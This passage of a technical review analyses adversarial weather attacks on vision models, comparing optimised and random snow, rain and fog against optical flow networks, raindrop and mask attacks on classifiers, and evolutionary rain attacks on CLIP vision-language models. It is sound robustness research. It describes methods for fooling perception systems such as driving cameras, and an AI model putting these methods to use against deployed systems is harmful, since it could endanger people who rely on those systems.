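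Fog made of 60 flat puffs only roughly follows the scattering equation. A distant wall usually has more puffs in front of it than a near one, so contrast falls with distance, but in steps rather than smoothly.

The particles are consistent within a pair of frames, but the program creates a new set for the next pair, so a frame shared by two consecutive pairs has different snow in each. The renderer can therefore test a model that compares two frames, but it can't show whether an error would last for a second of driving.

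*RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that uses random weather and no optimisation, removed several of these shortcuts. Its particles follow paths over many frames and appear consistently in both images of a stereo camera, and light from the surroundings affects their colour. For fog, it returned to the scattering equation, with a visibility range of 45. It also replaced additive blending with Meshkin's sum, which extended the risk of negative weights to snow and rain. The rain alters about 90% of an image's pixels and the snow about 60%, so overlaps must be common, although faint particles can overlap many times before the sum exceeds 1.

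### Depth, camera poses and computing time

The renderer needs depth maps and camera poses, which limits the scenes it can be used on. Schmalfuss and colleagues mainly used Sintel, a dataset made from an open-source animated film, which comes with exact depth and camera data. For the real street scenes of KITTI, they filled gaps in the depth maps by interpolation and estimated the camera's movement from stationary parts of the scene.

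Errors in estimated depth undermine the sharp occlusion edges. Oei and colleagues computed depth from stereo pairs with a neural network whose disparities, the horizontal shifts between the left and right images, were wrong by 1.09 pixels on average. Depth is inversely proportional to disparity, so for an object at depth 10 with a disparity of 20 pixels, an error of that size changes the estimated depth by about half a unit, almost 30 times the width of the transition at $\beta = 250$. Flakes near the object would then appear in front of it when they should be hidden, or be hidden when they should be visible. Oei and colleagues could judge the accuracy of the camera poses only by whether the resulting motion looked realistic.

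The sharpness $\beta$ also depends on the unit of length. A value of 250 per unit gives a transition 1.8 cm wide if the unit is a metre, and 1.8 m wide if the unit is 100 m. Anyone who moves the renderer to a new dataset has to rescale $\beta$, along with the fall distance, the depth of peak opacity and the learning rate for the offsets.

Optimising snow on Sintel's test set can take several days on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre graphics processor. The attack runs separately for each pair of frames, taking 750 steps, and each step draws all the particles into both frames, runs the model and computes the gradients. Many of the experiments use a subset of 115 pairs, which still requires 86,250 steps for each combination of model and weather. I-FGSM, one of the pixel-noise attacks that Schmalfuss and colleagues ran for comparison, needed 25 steps per pair. They consider the weather attack's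 computing time acceptable because testing happens offline.

Random weather takes far less computation to test. Schmalfuss and colleagues have published images of Sintel with random snow, rain, sparks and fog, so a tester can measure a model's error on them without running the renderer. These images provide only one random draw per pair of frames, whereas the attack adjusts the weather over 750 steps to increase the error. Testing 750 random draws of snow would need no gradients, but the program would have to create a new set of particles for each draw, which is slow in large scenes.

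## What optimised weather does to motion estimation

Schmalfuss and colleagues attacked six optical flow networks on frames from the Sintel film. Optimised snow disturbed the three most accurate networks more than twice as much as random snow did. The less accurate networks mostly ended up with larger errors, but random snow alone produced most of that error.

The accurate networks are RAFT and two that build on its design, GMA and FlowFormer. FlowNet2 and SpyNet are older and less accurate. FlowNetCRobust is an older design modified to resist adversarial patches, which are small patterns pasted into the image. All the attacks are white-box.

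### Two measures that run in opposite directions

In the 2022 paper, Schmalfuss and colleagues measured the average endpoint error (AEE) between the network's estimate on the snowy frames and the attacker's target. The target is zero motion, so the AEE is the average motion the network estimates, in pixels, and a lower value means a stronger attack.

In the 2023 paper, Schmalfuss and colleagues measured the average endpoint error (AEE) between the network's motion estimates on the clean frames and on the snowy ones. A higher AEE means the snow changed the estimates more.

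The two measures can disagree about the same attack. Suppose a network estimates a motion of 12 pixels to the right on clean frames, 22 pixels under random snow and 3 pixels under optimised snow. The distance to the target of zero motion falls from 22 to 3, so the attack has nearly succeeded. But the distance from the clean estimate falls from 10 to 9, so by that measure optimisation appears to have achieved nothing.

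Something like this probably happens with FlowNet2. Under the random snow of the 2022 paper, its motion estimates average 21.93 pixels, compared with 12.25 for GMA and 13.29 for SpyNet on the same frames, so random snow seems to make FlowNet2 greatly overestimate motion. Optimisation cuts its average by 85%, to 3.19 pixels, compared with about 65% for GMA and SpyNet. Optimisation therefore affects FlowNet2 the most by the 2022 measure, although it increases FlowNet2's disturbance by the smallest factor under the 2023 measure.

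Neither measure uses the true motion, so both can count a change as damage even when the new estimate is no worse than the old one.

### Random and optimised snow on the same frames

The 2023 paper has a matched comparison on 115 frame pairs, the first five from each Sintel scene. It uses 3,000 grey flakes per pair and optimises their positions, colour and opacity. White snow allows a second comparison, because Schmalfuss and colleagues report random and optimised results on the full Sintel training set, though in separate tables. The figures are AEE from the clean estimate, in pixels.

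| Network | Grey, random | Grey, optimised | Ratio | White, random | White, optimised | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 10.23 | 14.23 | 1.4 | 11.95 | 16.83 | 1.4 |
| FlowNetCRobust | 10.68 | 16.01 | 1.5 | 10.29 | 16.28 | 1.6 |
| SpyNet | 4.42 | 7.78 | 1.8 | 6.75 | 9.94 | 1.5 |
| RAFT | 3.80 | 8.32 | 2.2 | 5.03 | 10.32 | 2.1 |
| GMA | 3.77 | 9.50 | 2.5 | 4.14 | 9.85 | 2.4 |
| FlowFormer | 2.56 | 5.71 | 2.2 | 3.27 | 7.10 | 2.2 |

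The two comparisons agree closely. Optimisation adds 3 to 6 pixels for every network, and the ratios are higher for the accurate networks mainly because random snow disturbs them less.

For GMA and FlowFormer, optimising 3,000 snowflakes does more damage than increasing their number to 5,000. With 5,000 random white flakes, GMA's disturbance is 7.91 pixels and FlowFormer's is 5.53, both below what 3,000 optimised flakes cause. For FlowNet2, however, 4,000 random flakes (17.01 pixels) do slightly more damage than 3,000 optimised ones.

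The figures for random snow are averages over many frame pairs, with one snowfall per pair. They don't show how much the disturbance varies between snowfalls on the same pair, so it's unclear whether the optimised snow is a one-in-a-hundred case or practically impossible. Rendering a few hundred random snowfalls for each of a few pairs would help answer this.

### Moving the flakes or changing their colour

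Schmalfuss and colleagues also optimised the grey flakes' parameters separately. Of the two position offsets, only the second-frame one changes how a flake moves.

| Network | Random | Starting position only | Second-frame offset only | Both offsets | Colour and opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 10.23 | 13.54 | 11.99 | 14.08 | 14.06 |
| FlowNetCRobust | 10.68 | 15.65 | 14.21 | 15.87 | 16.71 |
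| SpyNet | 4.42 | 7.08 | 5.64 | 7.71 | 8.94 |
| RAFT | 3.80 | 7.39 | 5.83 | 8.27 | 7.39 |
| GMA | 3.77 | 8.64 | 6.69 | 9.42 | 8.99 |
| FlowFormer | 2.56 | 5.33 | 4.04 | 5.49 | 5.84 |

The starting positions matter most for plausibility. When the optimiser can change only these, every flake keeps its ordinary colour and falls exactly as it would in random snow, yet the attack still achieves between 79% and 93% of the increase it gets from optimising everything. The shifts are also small, typically a few pixels or less. The attack therefore keeps most of its strength under a strict limit on geometry and motion, unlike AdvHaze, which lost almost all of its strength when the haze had to be uniform. However, the limit doesn't make the arrangement of flakes more likely to occur.

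Changing colour and opacity is less plausible because each flake gets its own brightness. At the learning rate used for these runs, a mid-grey flake could end up with a brightness between about 0.18 and 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1.

For FlowNetCRobust, SpyNet and FlowFormer, optimising colour and opacity alone did more damage than optimising all parameters jointly. A perfect optimiser would not produce this result, because the joint attack could match the narrower one by leaving positions unchanged. The joint runs probably fell short because their small learning rate left colour and opacity almost fixed. Their results therefore understate what the attack could do, and separate learning rates for position and colour would probably make it stronger.

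This also weakens the conclusion that RAFT and GMA are more sensitive to the flakes' motion while the other three are more sensitive to their colour. The two kinds of parameter had different learning rates and units, so larger position steps might reverse the result for some networks.

### Rain, sparks and fog

For the other effects, the random results cover the full training set and the optimised results cover only the 115 pairs. Each cell gives the random figure first and the optimised figure second.

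| Network | Rain | Sparks | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 10.86 / 21.95 | 12.57 / 22.76 | 4.72 / 2.32 |
| FlowNetCRobust | 11.52 / 19.85 | 12.07 / 19.54 | 5.25 / 3.37 |
| SpyNet | 4.64 / 8.37 | 4.21 / 8.25 | 5.87 / 2.28 |
| RAFT | 3.50 / 9.53 | 3.74 / 8.72 | 3.59 / 0.92 |
| GMA | 2.49 / 8.22 | 2.95 / 9.39 | 3.66 / 0.97 |
| FlowFormer | 2.05 / 5.82 | 3.03 / 6.41 | 3.24 / 0.73 |

Schmalfuss and colleagues optimised white snow on both the full set and the subset of 115 pairs, so its results show how much the choice of frames matters. FlowNet2's figure is 27% higher on the subset (21.37 against 16.83), but the other networks' figures are at most 12% higher. The choice of frames therefore can't explain why rain disturbs RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer about three times as much after optimisation. Sparks, small glowing particles that drift upwards, follow a similar pattern.

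By contrast, optimised fog appears to do less damage than random fog. For GMA, the figure falls from 3.66 with random fog to 0.97 with optimised fog.

Optimisation is an unlikely cause, since the attack could hardly change the fog. Its learning rate was just as small, so colour and opacity stayed almost fixed. Moving a puff hundreds of pixels wide by 4 pixels also hardly changes the picture. If a white puff is at most 7.5% opaque and fades evenly over 200 pixels, the shift changes a dark pixel by about 0.0015, less than half a grey level. Random fog would therefore probably produce similar figures on the same frames with the same rendering settings.

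The remaining possible causes are the frames and the settings. The 115 frame pairs may suit fog badly, although they are slightly worse than average for snow. The rendering may also have differed, either in the blending or in the depth edges, which are soft in the fog attack and sharp in plain rendering. A sharp edge leaves a hard line where a puff meets a wall, and that line could shift between frames when the camera moves, causing a network to estimate false motion.

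Schmalfuss and colleagues give no random-fog result for the 115 pairs in their supplement, so we can't tell from the published figures whether optimisation made the fog more harmful. Even random fog disturbed the six networks on KITTI's street scenes, by between 2.98 pixels (RAFT) and 11.48 (SpyNet). Measuring the disturbance on the 115 pairs before the first optimisation step would supply the missing control.

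### Snow compared with pixel noise

Schmalfuss and colleagues compared optimised snow with two Lp attacks on the full training set. I-FGSM can change each pixel by at most 0.005, or just over one grey level. *A Perturbation-Constrained Adversarial Attack for Evaluating the Robustness of Optical Flow* (Schmalfuss, Scholze and Bruhn, 2022) introduced PCFA, which limits the $L_2$ norm of the total change and was the strongest published attack on optical flow at the time. All figures are AEE from the clean estimate, and the last column is the difference between optimised and random white snow.

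| Network | PCFA | I-FGSM | Optimised snow | Added by optimising the snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 11.77 | 7.58 | 16.83 | 4.88 |
| FlowNetCRobust | 13.82 | 13.69 | 16.28 | 5.99 |
| SpyNet | 7.83 | 5.07 | 9.94 | 3.19 |
| RAFT | 12.96 | 11.07 | 10.32 | 5.29 |
| GMA | 12.83 | 11.40 | 9.85 | 5.71 |
| FlowFormer | 14.68 | 12.35 | 7.10 | 3.83 |

From these results, Schmalfuss and colleagues conclude that networks with good robustness to pixel noise are "particularly vulnerable to adversarial weather". FlowNet2 fits this claim, since it is the second least sensitive to PCFA and the most sensitive to snow. The reverse holds for FlowFormer, which is the most sensitive to PCFA and the least sensitive to snow.

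The results for the other four networks barely support the claim. SpyNet resists PCFA best by a wide margin, but optimised snow disturbs it about as much as it disturbs RAFT and GMA. FlowNetCRobust does badly against both attacks. Across all six networks, the rank correlation between the PCFA and snow figures is about −0.3, far too weak to establish a pattern from so few cases.

The claim also overstates the optimiser's effect, because ordinary snow does some of the damage. Random white snow changes FlowNet2's estimates by 11.95 pixels, slightly more than PCFA does, and optimising the snow adds only 4.88. Optimisation adds the least, in pixels, for SpyNet, the network most robust to pixel noise. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that FlowNet2 and FlowNetCRobust handle any snow badly, while RAFT, GMA and FlowFormer handle random snow fairly well but lose much of that advantage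 when an optimiser places the flakes.

### Why random snow disturbs some networks less

Schmalfuss and colleagues offer an explanation based on how networks handle single particles. An accurate network detects a single flake's motion and confines it to a small circle in the estimated flow, as the paper's sample images show. FlowNet2 and SpyNet produce coarser estimates that spread a flake's motion over a larger area of the background.

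This explains why GMA starts from a lower figure under random snow, but not why the attack works. Optimised flakes fall almost exactly as random ones do, so the attack would hardly affect a network that assigned each flake's motion only to that flake's pixels. In the sample images, however, the attack removes much of the estimated motion across the whole scene, even though the flakes and the camera are moving.

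The explanation also raises a doubt about the 2023 measure, because a network that correctly estimates the motion of a flake gets a worse score wherever the flake covers the background. Oei and colleagues tested for this effect in RobustSpring by leaving out pixels the rain had altered. Even when they left out all of these pixels, about 90% of the image, the scores changed by at most 5%. Correctly tracked raindrops therefore contribute little to the scores, and the networks do estimate the background's motion wrongly. Oei and colleagues agree that accurate networks keep the errors closer to the particles, but they find only a weak link between accuracy and robustness.

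### Transfer between networks

Only the 2022 paper tests whether attacks transfer between networks. Schmalfuss and colleagues optimised snow against each of three networks and ran the other two on the resulting snowy images. These figures are distances to the zero-motion target, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Tested network | Random snow | Snow made for SpyNet | Snow made for FlowNet2 | Snow made for GMA |
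|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyNet | 13.29 | **4.54** | 13.80 | 13.44 |
| FlowNet2 | 21.93 | 16.54 | **3.19** | 14.21 |
| GMA | 12.25 | 10.33 | 10.67 | **4.42** |

Snow optimised for another network moves GMA's motion estimate 1.6 to 1.9 pixels towards the target, between a fifth and a quarter as far as snow optimised for GMA does. SpyNet's estimate doesn't move towards the target at all.

FlowNet2 appears to be the most affected, but its result is ambiguous. It seems to overestimate motion under random snow, so the fall from 21.93 to 14.21 pixels under transferred snow brings it closer to GMA's and SpyNet's estimates and may be an improvement. Measuring the distance from the clean estimate would resolve this, and would also show whether transferred snow shifts SpyNet's estimate in some direction other than towards zero.

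Schmalfuss and colleagues suggest optimising the snow over several images and networks at once to improve transfer. Otherwise, a tester who wants worst-case snow for a new network has to run the attack again.

### Newer networks under random weather

The RobustSpring and KITTI-FC benchmarks cover newer networks, but both sample their weather at random. They show which networks handle ordinary rendered snow and rain, but not how much optimising the weather would increase the errors.

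Oei and colleagues tested nine networks on RobustSpring without training any of them on its scenes. SEA-RAFT, from 2024, is the most accurate on clean frames. The table gives each network's error against the true motion on clean frames, followed by the AEE between its estimates for clean and weathered frames. For snow and rain, it also gives the percentage of pixels whose estimate shifts by more than one pixel.

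| Network | Clean error | Snow | Snow, % shifted | Rain | Rain, % shifted | Fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEA-RAFT | 0.36 | 8.54 | 61 | 16.73 | 37 | 1.20 |
| MS-RAFT+ | 0.64 | 4.69 | 33 | 19.99 | 37 | 0.91 |
| FlowFormer | 0.72 | 7.92 | 40 | 11.13 | 34 | 0.86 |
| GMA | 0.91 | 5.30 | 41 | 33.00 | 44 | 0.84 |
| GMFlow | 0.94 | 3.60 | 71 | 8.60 | 64 | 0.80 |
| FlowNet2 | 1.04 | 39.79 | 69 | 63.71 | 48 | 1.74 |
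| RAFT | 1.48 | 7.16 | 37 | 42.41 | 39 | 1.97 |
| PWC-Net | 2.29 | 39.73 | 91 | 40.18 | 74 | 16.84 |
| SpyNet | 4.16 | 12.08 | 74 | 18.20 | 69 | 5.20 |

On clean frames, SEA-RAFT's error is a quarter of RAFT's, but snow disturbs it more. FlowNet2 is also more accurate than RAFT on these frames, yet snow disturbs it more than five times as much as RAFT. Accuracy on clean frames alone therefore doesn't predict how much snow disturbs a network, and the network's design must matter too.

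The choice of measure also changes the ranking. GMFlow has the lowest average disturbance in both snow and rain, but most of its pixels shift by more than one pixel. Far fewer of RAFT's pixels shift that much in rain, but some of them must shift by a hundred pixels or more to produce its average of 42.41.

Large pretrained vision models haven't solved the problem. Chanda and Kumar (2026), in *Foundation Model Driven Optical Flow*, combined features from two such models with GMFlow's matching method and trained the resulting network on Spring, the dataset behind RobustSpring. Rain still changed the network's flow estimates by 13.03 pixels and snow by 8.94, both more than for GMFlow. The two networks had different training, so the pretrained features may not be the cause. SEA-RAFT scores best in the 2026 challenge table that Chanda and Kumar report, where the score combines accuracy on clean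 images with stability under all 20 of RobustSpring's image corruptions.

KITTI-FC uses real street scenes with rendered corruptions. *Towards Dependable Optical Flow* (Yi, Shi and colleagues, 2024) used it to test the effect of extra training on clean KITTI images. SEA-RAFT's clean error fell from 3.8 to 1.7 pixels, but its disturbance under snow rose from 14.0 to 43.6. GMA's disturbance under snow rose from 12.0 to 51.1, while that of DPFlow, a network from 2025, fell slightly from 11.9 to 11.1. SEA-RAFT's disturbance under fog fell from 3.7 to 1.6, so the extra training doesn't weaken a network against all weather.

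The snow in KITTI-FC is unrealistic, however, because Yi and colleagues draw new flakes for the second frame and keep only the general direction of fall. No flake can be followed from one frame to the next, so a network that tracks individual flakes well would have no advantage. This may partly explain why the results differ so much from those on RobustSpring, where each flake follows a continuous path.

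Better scores on the standard clean datasets may not carry over to real video either. Reijalt, Gielisse and colleagues tested networks on 8,204 real frame pairs in *On the Real-World Generalisability of Optical Flow Models* (2026). Among networks that beat RAFT on Sintel, KITTI and Spring, further gains on those datasets brought little or no improvement on real video, and sometimes worse results. Their collection has categories for lighting changes and large movements but none for weather. *Adverse Weather Optical Flow* (2024) provides real scenes in rain, fog and snow with several moving objects. Running the networks on those scenes could show whether their ranking under rendered weather holds in real weather.

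## Weather attacks that use no gradients

Some weather attacks work without a differentiable renderer. Except for fakeWeather, which doesn't search, they either try weather effects at random or evolve them over many rounds, using only the model's outputs to choose among them.

### Fixed masks for rain, snow and hail

*fakeWeather* (Marchisio, Caramia and colleagues, 2022) introduces three masks that imitate water, snow and hail on a camera lens. Later papers cite them alongside optimised attacks, but the masks are neither differentiable nor optimised. Each mask overwrites a set of pixels with a single colour, light grey for water and near-white for snow and hail. The program needs only the image size, never queries the model, and puts the same mask on every image.

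The rain mask divides the image with a V. It places five-pixel crosses densely below the V, because drops tend to gather in the bottom corners, and scatters pairs of pixels and short vertical lines above it. The hail mask consists of irregularly placed clumps of eight pixels. The published rules don't specify exactly where each cross or clump goes, so they aren't enough to calculate either mask's coverage.

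The snow rule places one-pixel flakes in a fixed pattern on every second row. In the middle third of the image, every third pixel on these rows is a flake. In the top and bottom thirds, the flake rows alternate between a flake every third pixel and one every sixth. A 32 by 32 image therefore has 11 rows of 11 flakes and 5 rows of 6, for a total of 151 flakes, which overwrite 14.7% of its 1,024 pixels. In large images the share approaches 13.9%. Real snow doesn't land in a grid, and flakes on a lens would be blurred.

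Marchisio and colleagues applied the masks to 200 test images from CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. They tested LeNet-5 (a small early network), ResNet-32, and CapsNet (meant to capture how the parts of an object fit together). The table gives success rates in percent, next to each network's error on clean test images.

| Network | Clean error | fakeRain | fakeSnow | fakeHail |
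|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-5 | 25.1 | 72 | 75.5 | 82.5 |
| ResNet-32 | 7.7 | 67 | 79.5 | 78.5 |
| CapsNet | 20.2 | 36 | 30 | 63 |

Marchisio and colleagues calculate the success rate by dividing the number of misclassified images by all 200, and they mention no step that removes images the network already got wrong. In one of their examples, LeNet-5 misclassifies a bird as an aeroplane even without a mask. Subtracting the clean error reduces fakeSnow's success rate against CapsNet from 30 points to about 10, and leaves about 72 points against ResNet-32.

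The paper also reports no test with random dots of the same colour and coverage. Overwriting a seventh of such a small image may well cause most of these errors however the dots are arranged, so the results are weak evidence about the effects of snow.

For comparison, the fakeSnow paper lists an attack that changes one, three or five pixels. Its figures for this attack match those Hyperparticle published in *one pixel attack keras*, based on 100 images per experiment. That software uses differential evolution, which keeps a population of candidate pixels, combines their positions and colours, and replaces a candidate whenever a new one lowers the network's confidence more. Three pixels chosen this way fool ResNet-32 on 79% of images, about as many as fakeSnow's 151 fixed pixels do. With a population of 400 and up to 75 rounds, the search can take about 30,000 queries per image.

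The two rates may not be strictly comparable. The one-pixel attack succeeds on 19% of images against CapsNet, slightly below that network's error rate on clean images, so the pixel experiments probably excluded images that the network already misclassified.

### Random search over raindrops on the lens

In *AdvRain*, Guesmi, Hanif and Shafique (2023) call fakeWeather's patterns unrealistic and pixelated. They model a drop on the lens as a patch of blur, shaped like a circle joined to an oval. The program replaces every pixel inside this outline with a weighted average of its neighbours and adds a fish-eye distortion. Drops that collide merge into one.

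The attacker chooses only the drops' positions. With the number and radius fixed, 20 drops have 40 adjustable coordinates, and one arrangement has to work for all images of a class. Unlike streaks and flakes optimised for single images, the drops have no brightness of their own to adjust, so the attacker has far less freedom to draw a harmful pattern.

The search first uses Grad-CAM to find the parts of an image that most influence a classifier's decision. It then picks random positions within those parts, renders a drop at each, and keeps the position that lowers accuracy most. No gradient passes through the drop renderer, but Grad-CAM uses the classifier's gradients, so the published attack needs white-box access.

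Guesmi and colleagues tested VGG-19 on ten ImageNet classes and ResNet-34 on Caltech-101, a set of object photographs. Both models start at 100% accuracy. Twenty drops with a radius of 10 pixels lower VGG-19's accuracy to 59% and ResNet-34's to 69%. Twenty drops with a radius of 15 pixels lower them to 37% and 55%. The abstract reports losses of more than 45 and 40 points with 20 drops, but these figures hold only for the larger drops. Without overlaps, the circles of the larger drops would cover about 28% of a 224 by 224 image, compared with about 13% for the smaller ones.

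Some of the errors are probably mild. With 20 small drops, accuracy falls to 22% for Walker hounds but only to 82% for parrots. Guesmi and colleagues point out that ImageNet has 120 dog categories, many of which look alike, so a little blur can make a classifier mistake one breed for another.

The placement of the drops affects accuracy. In one example, a random arrangement leaves accuracy at 97%, another arrangement that the search did not select leaves it at 76%, and the selected one lowers it to 40%. Guesmi and colleagues treat the 3-point loss from the random arrangement as the effect of natural rain and compare it with the 60-point loss from their attack. But the two unselected arrangements differ by 21 points, so a single one is a poor baseline.

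Guesmi and colleagues propose printing the drops on a translucent sticker and putting it over the lens. This would avoid the main objection to weather as a covert attack, which is that a person can't arrange rain. They warn that misalignment, lighting or a different lens could weaken the sticker's effect, but they report no accuracy for photographs taken through one. All the figures above come from simulated drops. A printed drop might also behave differently from a simulated one, because ink blocks or tints light as well as blurring the scene behind it.

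### Why one random draw is a weak control

A fair control gives random weather as many tries as the optimiser and keeps the most damaging one, because extra tries alone can make a large difference. If a random draw fools the model on a particular image with probability $p$, and the draws are independent, the worst of $N$ draws fools it with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N.$$

With $p = 0.05$ and $N = 25$, this is 72%. A study that compared a 25-step attack with one random draw could report a rise from 5% to 72% even if the optimiser were no better than random sampling.

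A test without weather shows the effect clearly. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by about 10% of their width or height, so the attacker had three parameters to choose. The table shows how accurate ordinary classifiers remained, in percent.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6 | 76.0 |
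| One random draw | 60.9 | 63.4 |
| 200 gradient steps | 62.7 | 63.1 |
| Worst of 10 random draws | 20.1 | 47.8 |
| Grid of 775 combinations | 2.8 | 31.4 |

On CIFAR-10, the grid search lowers accuracy by 58 points more than one random draw does, but trying ten random draws achieves 41 of those points. Gradient ascent does no better than a single draw. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss and found many low peaks where gradient ascent gets stuck. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) confirms that a grid search finds the most adversarial rotations and shifts.

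### Raindrops with and without gradients

In *Adversarial Attack with Raindrops* (2023), Liu, Lu and colleagues report the worst of $N$ random draws. They trained a neural network on 1,119 pairs of real photographs, with and without drops on glass, to add realistic drops to a clean image. (This is not the team that optimised lighting and shape in 2018.) A list of 64 numbers, drawn from a normal distribution, determines the drops. The black-box attack draws 25 such lists and succeeds if any of them fools the classifier. The white-box attack also starts from up to 25 random lists, but improves each with up to ten gradient steps.

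They ran both versions on four of the same classifiers, using the NIPS 2017 images. These are success rates in percent.

| Classifier | Worst of 25 random draws | With gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Inception v4 | 53.9 | 91.0 |
| Inception-ResNet v2 | 47.6 | 89.7 |
| ResNet-101 | 58.8 | 88.1 |
| Inception-ResNet v2, trained against pixel noise | 52.4 | 89.5 |

Random drops achieve more than half of the white-box success rate, and gradients add 29 to 42 percentage points. The comparison gives gradients an advantage, because the gradient version can try 250 images and the random version only 25. More random draws would narrow the gap, but perhaps not by much. In a separate test, raising the number of draws from 25 to 35 increased the success rate only from 63.4% to 67.1%. If every image were equally vulnerable, the formula above would predict 76%. The slower rise suggests that some images fail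 under almost any drops, while others rarely fail.

Liu and colleagues trained the generator to mislead a ResNet-50 as well as to look realistic, after finding that few images from a purely realistic generator fooled a classifier. Its random draws are therefore not quite ordinary rain. The worst of 25 draws from the purely realistic version would be a better estimate of the effect of rain without an attacker.

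They also tested real water by spraying drops on a sheet of glass, holding it between a camera and a screen, and moving it about for five seconds while the screen showed one image. At least one frame fooled the classifier for 92% of the NIPS 2017 images, and for 54% and 59% of the images in two traffic-sign collections. Nobody optimised these drops, so the experiment is good evidence that harmful patterns occur without an attacker.

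However, it is another worst-of-$N$ result, because one bad frame among the 150 in a five-second video at 30 frames per second counts as a success. The classifier could have been wrong in one frame or in most of them, and Liu and colleagues don't report the share. They also don't give a rate for dry glass. The two traffic-sign classifiers misread only about 2% of ordinary test images, so the drops probably caused most of their failures, though photographing a screen may have contributed.

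### Evolving rain against vision-language models

Hu, Chen and colleagues used an evolutionary search to attack CLIP models in *A Semantic Decoupling–Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies* (January 2026). A CLIP model converts an image and a set of captions into lists of numbers and picks the caption whose numbers best match the image's. The researchers tried to make a wrong caption match better than the right one.

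The first stage adjusts a single number. It blends the image $I$ with a fixed picture of rain $R$,

$$I^{(1)} = (1-w)\,I + w\,R,$$

and looks for a weight $w$ between 0.02 and 0.7 that brings the image close to a wrong answer. Penalties discourage large changes, but the upper limit is loose. At $w = 0.7$ the scene keeps only 30% of its contrast, as it would in thick uniform fog.

The second stage keeps $w$ fixed and adjusts the rain's brightness, density, streak length, streak width, direction and blur. It also adds several soft-edged lights, each with a position, a strength and a radius. The search method, CMA-ES, draws a small population of settings from a normal distribution, ranks them by how well they work, and moves the centre of the distribution towards the best. It also stretches the distribution along directions that have worked before. CMA-ES uses only the ranking, so the rain program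 doesn't have to be differentiable.

Hu and colleagues tested 300 COCO photographs from 30 categories. The last three columns show the accuracy loss in percentage points for the full attack and for versions with one component removed.

| CLIP model | Clean accuracy, % | Full attack | Without lights | Without raindrops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97 | 62 | 36 | 12 |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98 | 56 | 45 | 17 |
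| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98 | 40 | 31 | 13 |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93 | 39 | 27 | 20 |

Rain causes more of the damage than the lights do, but the lights add 9 to 26 points. The program multiplies the image by $0.5L + 0.5$, where $L$ is the brightness of the added lights, so any area the lights don't reach becomes half as bright. The result looks more like a dark street with lamps than ordinary daytime rain.

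Hu and colleagues then gave the same images to six captioning models and had GPT-4o score the captions. Scores were between 70 and 79 on clean images and fell by 22 to 34 points under attack. InstructBLIP fell the most, from 76.5 to 42.9. Part of a drop may reflect cautious wording, because the scoring instructions also deduct marks for words such as "maybe". When the models answered questions about the images, accuracy fell by 27 to 33 points. The captioning models use image encoders from the same CLIP families that the attack targeted, so these results show that the attack transfers to new tasks, but not that it transfers to other families of image encoders.

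Hu and colleagues don't compare their attack with random rain. This matters a lot because the first stage can cut an image's contrast by 70% and the second can halve its brightness, which might confuse a model without any search. Drawing the blending weight, rain settings and lights at random from the ranges that CMA-ES explored would show how much the search adds. Both methods should get the same number of tries, but the study doesn't report the number of rounds needed to work that out. It does report that populations larger than about 15 bring little further gain.

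### Weather written as a text prompt

An attack can also work without weather parameters. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, September 2026) uses a language model to propose changes to a photograph in words and an image generator to make them. In each round, the language model suggests a new background, a new kind of weather or atmosphere, and a new material or colour. The attack queries the classifier on each edited image and gives the language model the suggestion that worked best. It also tries combinations of suggestions, and in a second check, the language model rejects edits that look implausible or change the main object.

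Song and colleagues' attack fooled eight classifiers on 78% to 98% of 1,000 images, with at most 100 queries per image. Successful attacks needed 6 to 14 queries on average. The results aren't split by type of edit, so the share of successes that came from weather edits is unknown. A written description of fog also doesn't correspond to a specific visibility in metres, and the generator may change other details of the picture along with the weather.

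Reusing prompts gives better evidence of how common the failures are. Song and colleagues applied each successful prompt, unchanged, to 50 new images of the same class. Prompts found against the classifier Swin fooled 11 classifiers on an average of 43% of new images, compared with 31% for prompts found without guidance or combinations. The edits evidently don't depend on one particular image. Both figures may include images that a classifier misclassified before the edit, so the 12-point difference is more reliable than either rate.

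### What gradients add as the number of parameters grows

The searches vary widely in how much they can adjust and how many tries they need. The table includes two gradient attacks from earlier sections for comparison.

| Attack | Adjustable numbers | Tries per image |
|---|---|---|
| fakeWeather | none | none |
| AdvRain, 20 drops | 40, shared by a class | not reported |
| Generated raindrops, random | 64 | 25 |
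| Generated raindrops, with gradients | 64 | up to 250 |
| Rain and lights with CMA-ES | 7, plus 4 per light | not reported |
| Text prompts | a written description | up to 100 |
| Three-pixel search | 15 | about 30,000 |
| AdvHaze, uneven haze | about 100,000 | 10 |
| Snow against optical flow | at least 18,000 | 750 |

The text-prompt attack needs few queries but takes 26 seconds per image on an Nvidia B200 processor, because generating each edit is slow.

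Gradients matter most when there are many parameters. Without backpropagation, an attacker can estimate the gradient by nudging each parameter up and down. This takes two tries per parameter, so six rain settings need 12 tries and uneven haze with 100,000 parameters needs 200,000. Backpropagation computes the whole gradient at once. Evolutionary search also struggles at that scale. In *Optimistic Gradient Learning with Hessian Corrections for High-Dimensional Black-Box Optimization* (2025), the evolutionary method CMA-ES, used on its own, failed to find a satisfactory adversarial image when searching over more than 30,000 parameters.

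A simplified model shows why random search falls behind gradient attacks when there are many weather parameters. Suppose the $d$ parameters are independent and normally distributed, and the loss rises steadily in one direction. The best of 25 random draws lies on average about 2 standard deviations from the centre along that direction, and the best of 1,000 only about 3.2. A gradient attack that shifts every parameter by half a standard deviation, whichever way raises the loss, moves the weather up to $0.5\sqrt{d}$ standard deviations along the same direction. This is 1.2 for six parameters, 4 for 64 and 27 for 3,000.

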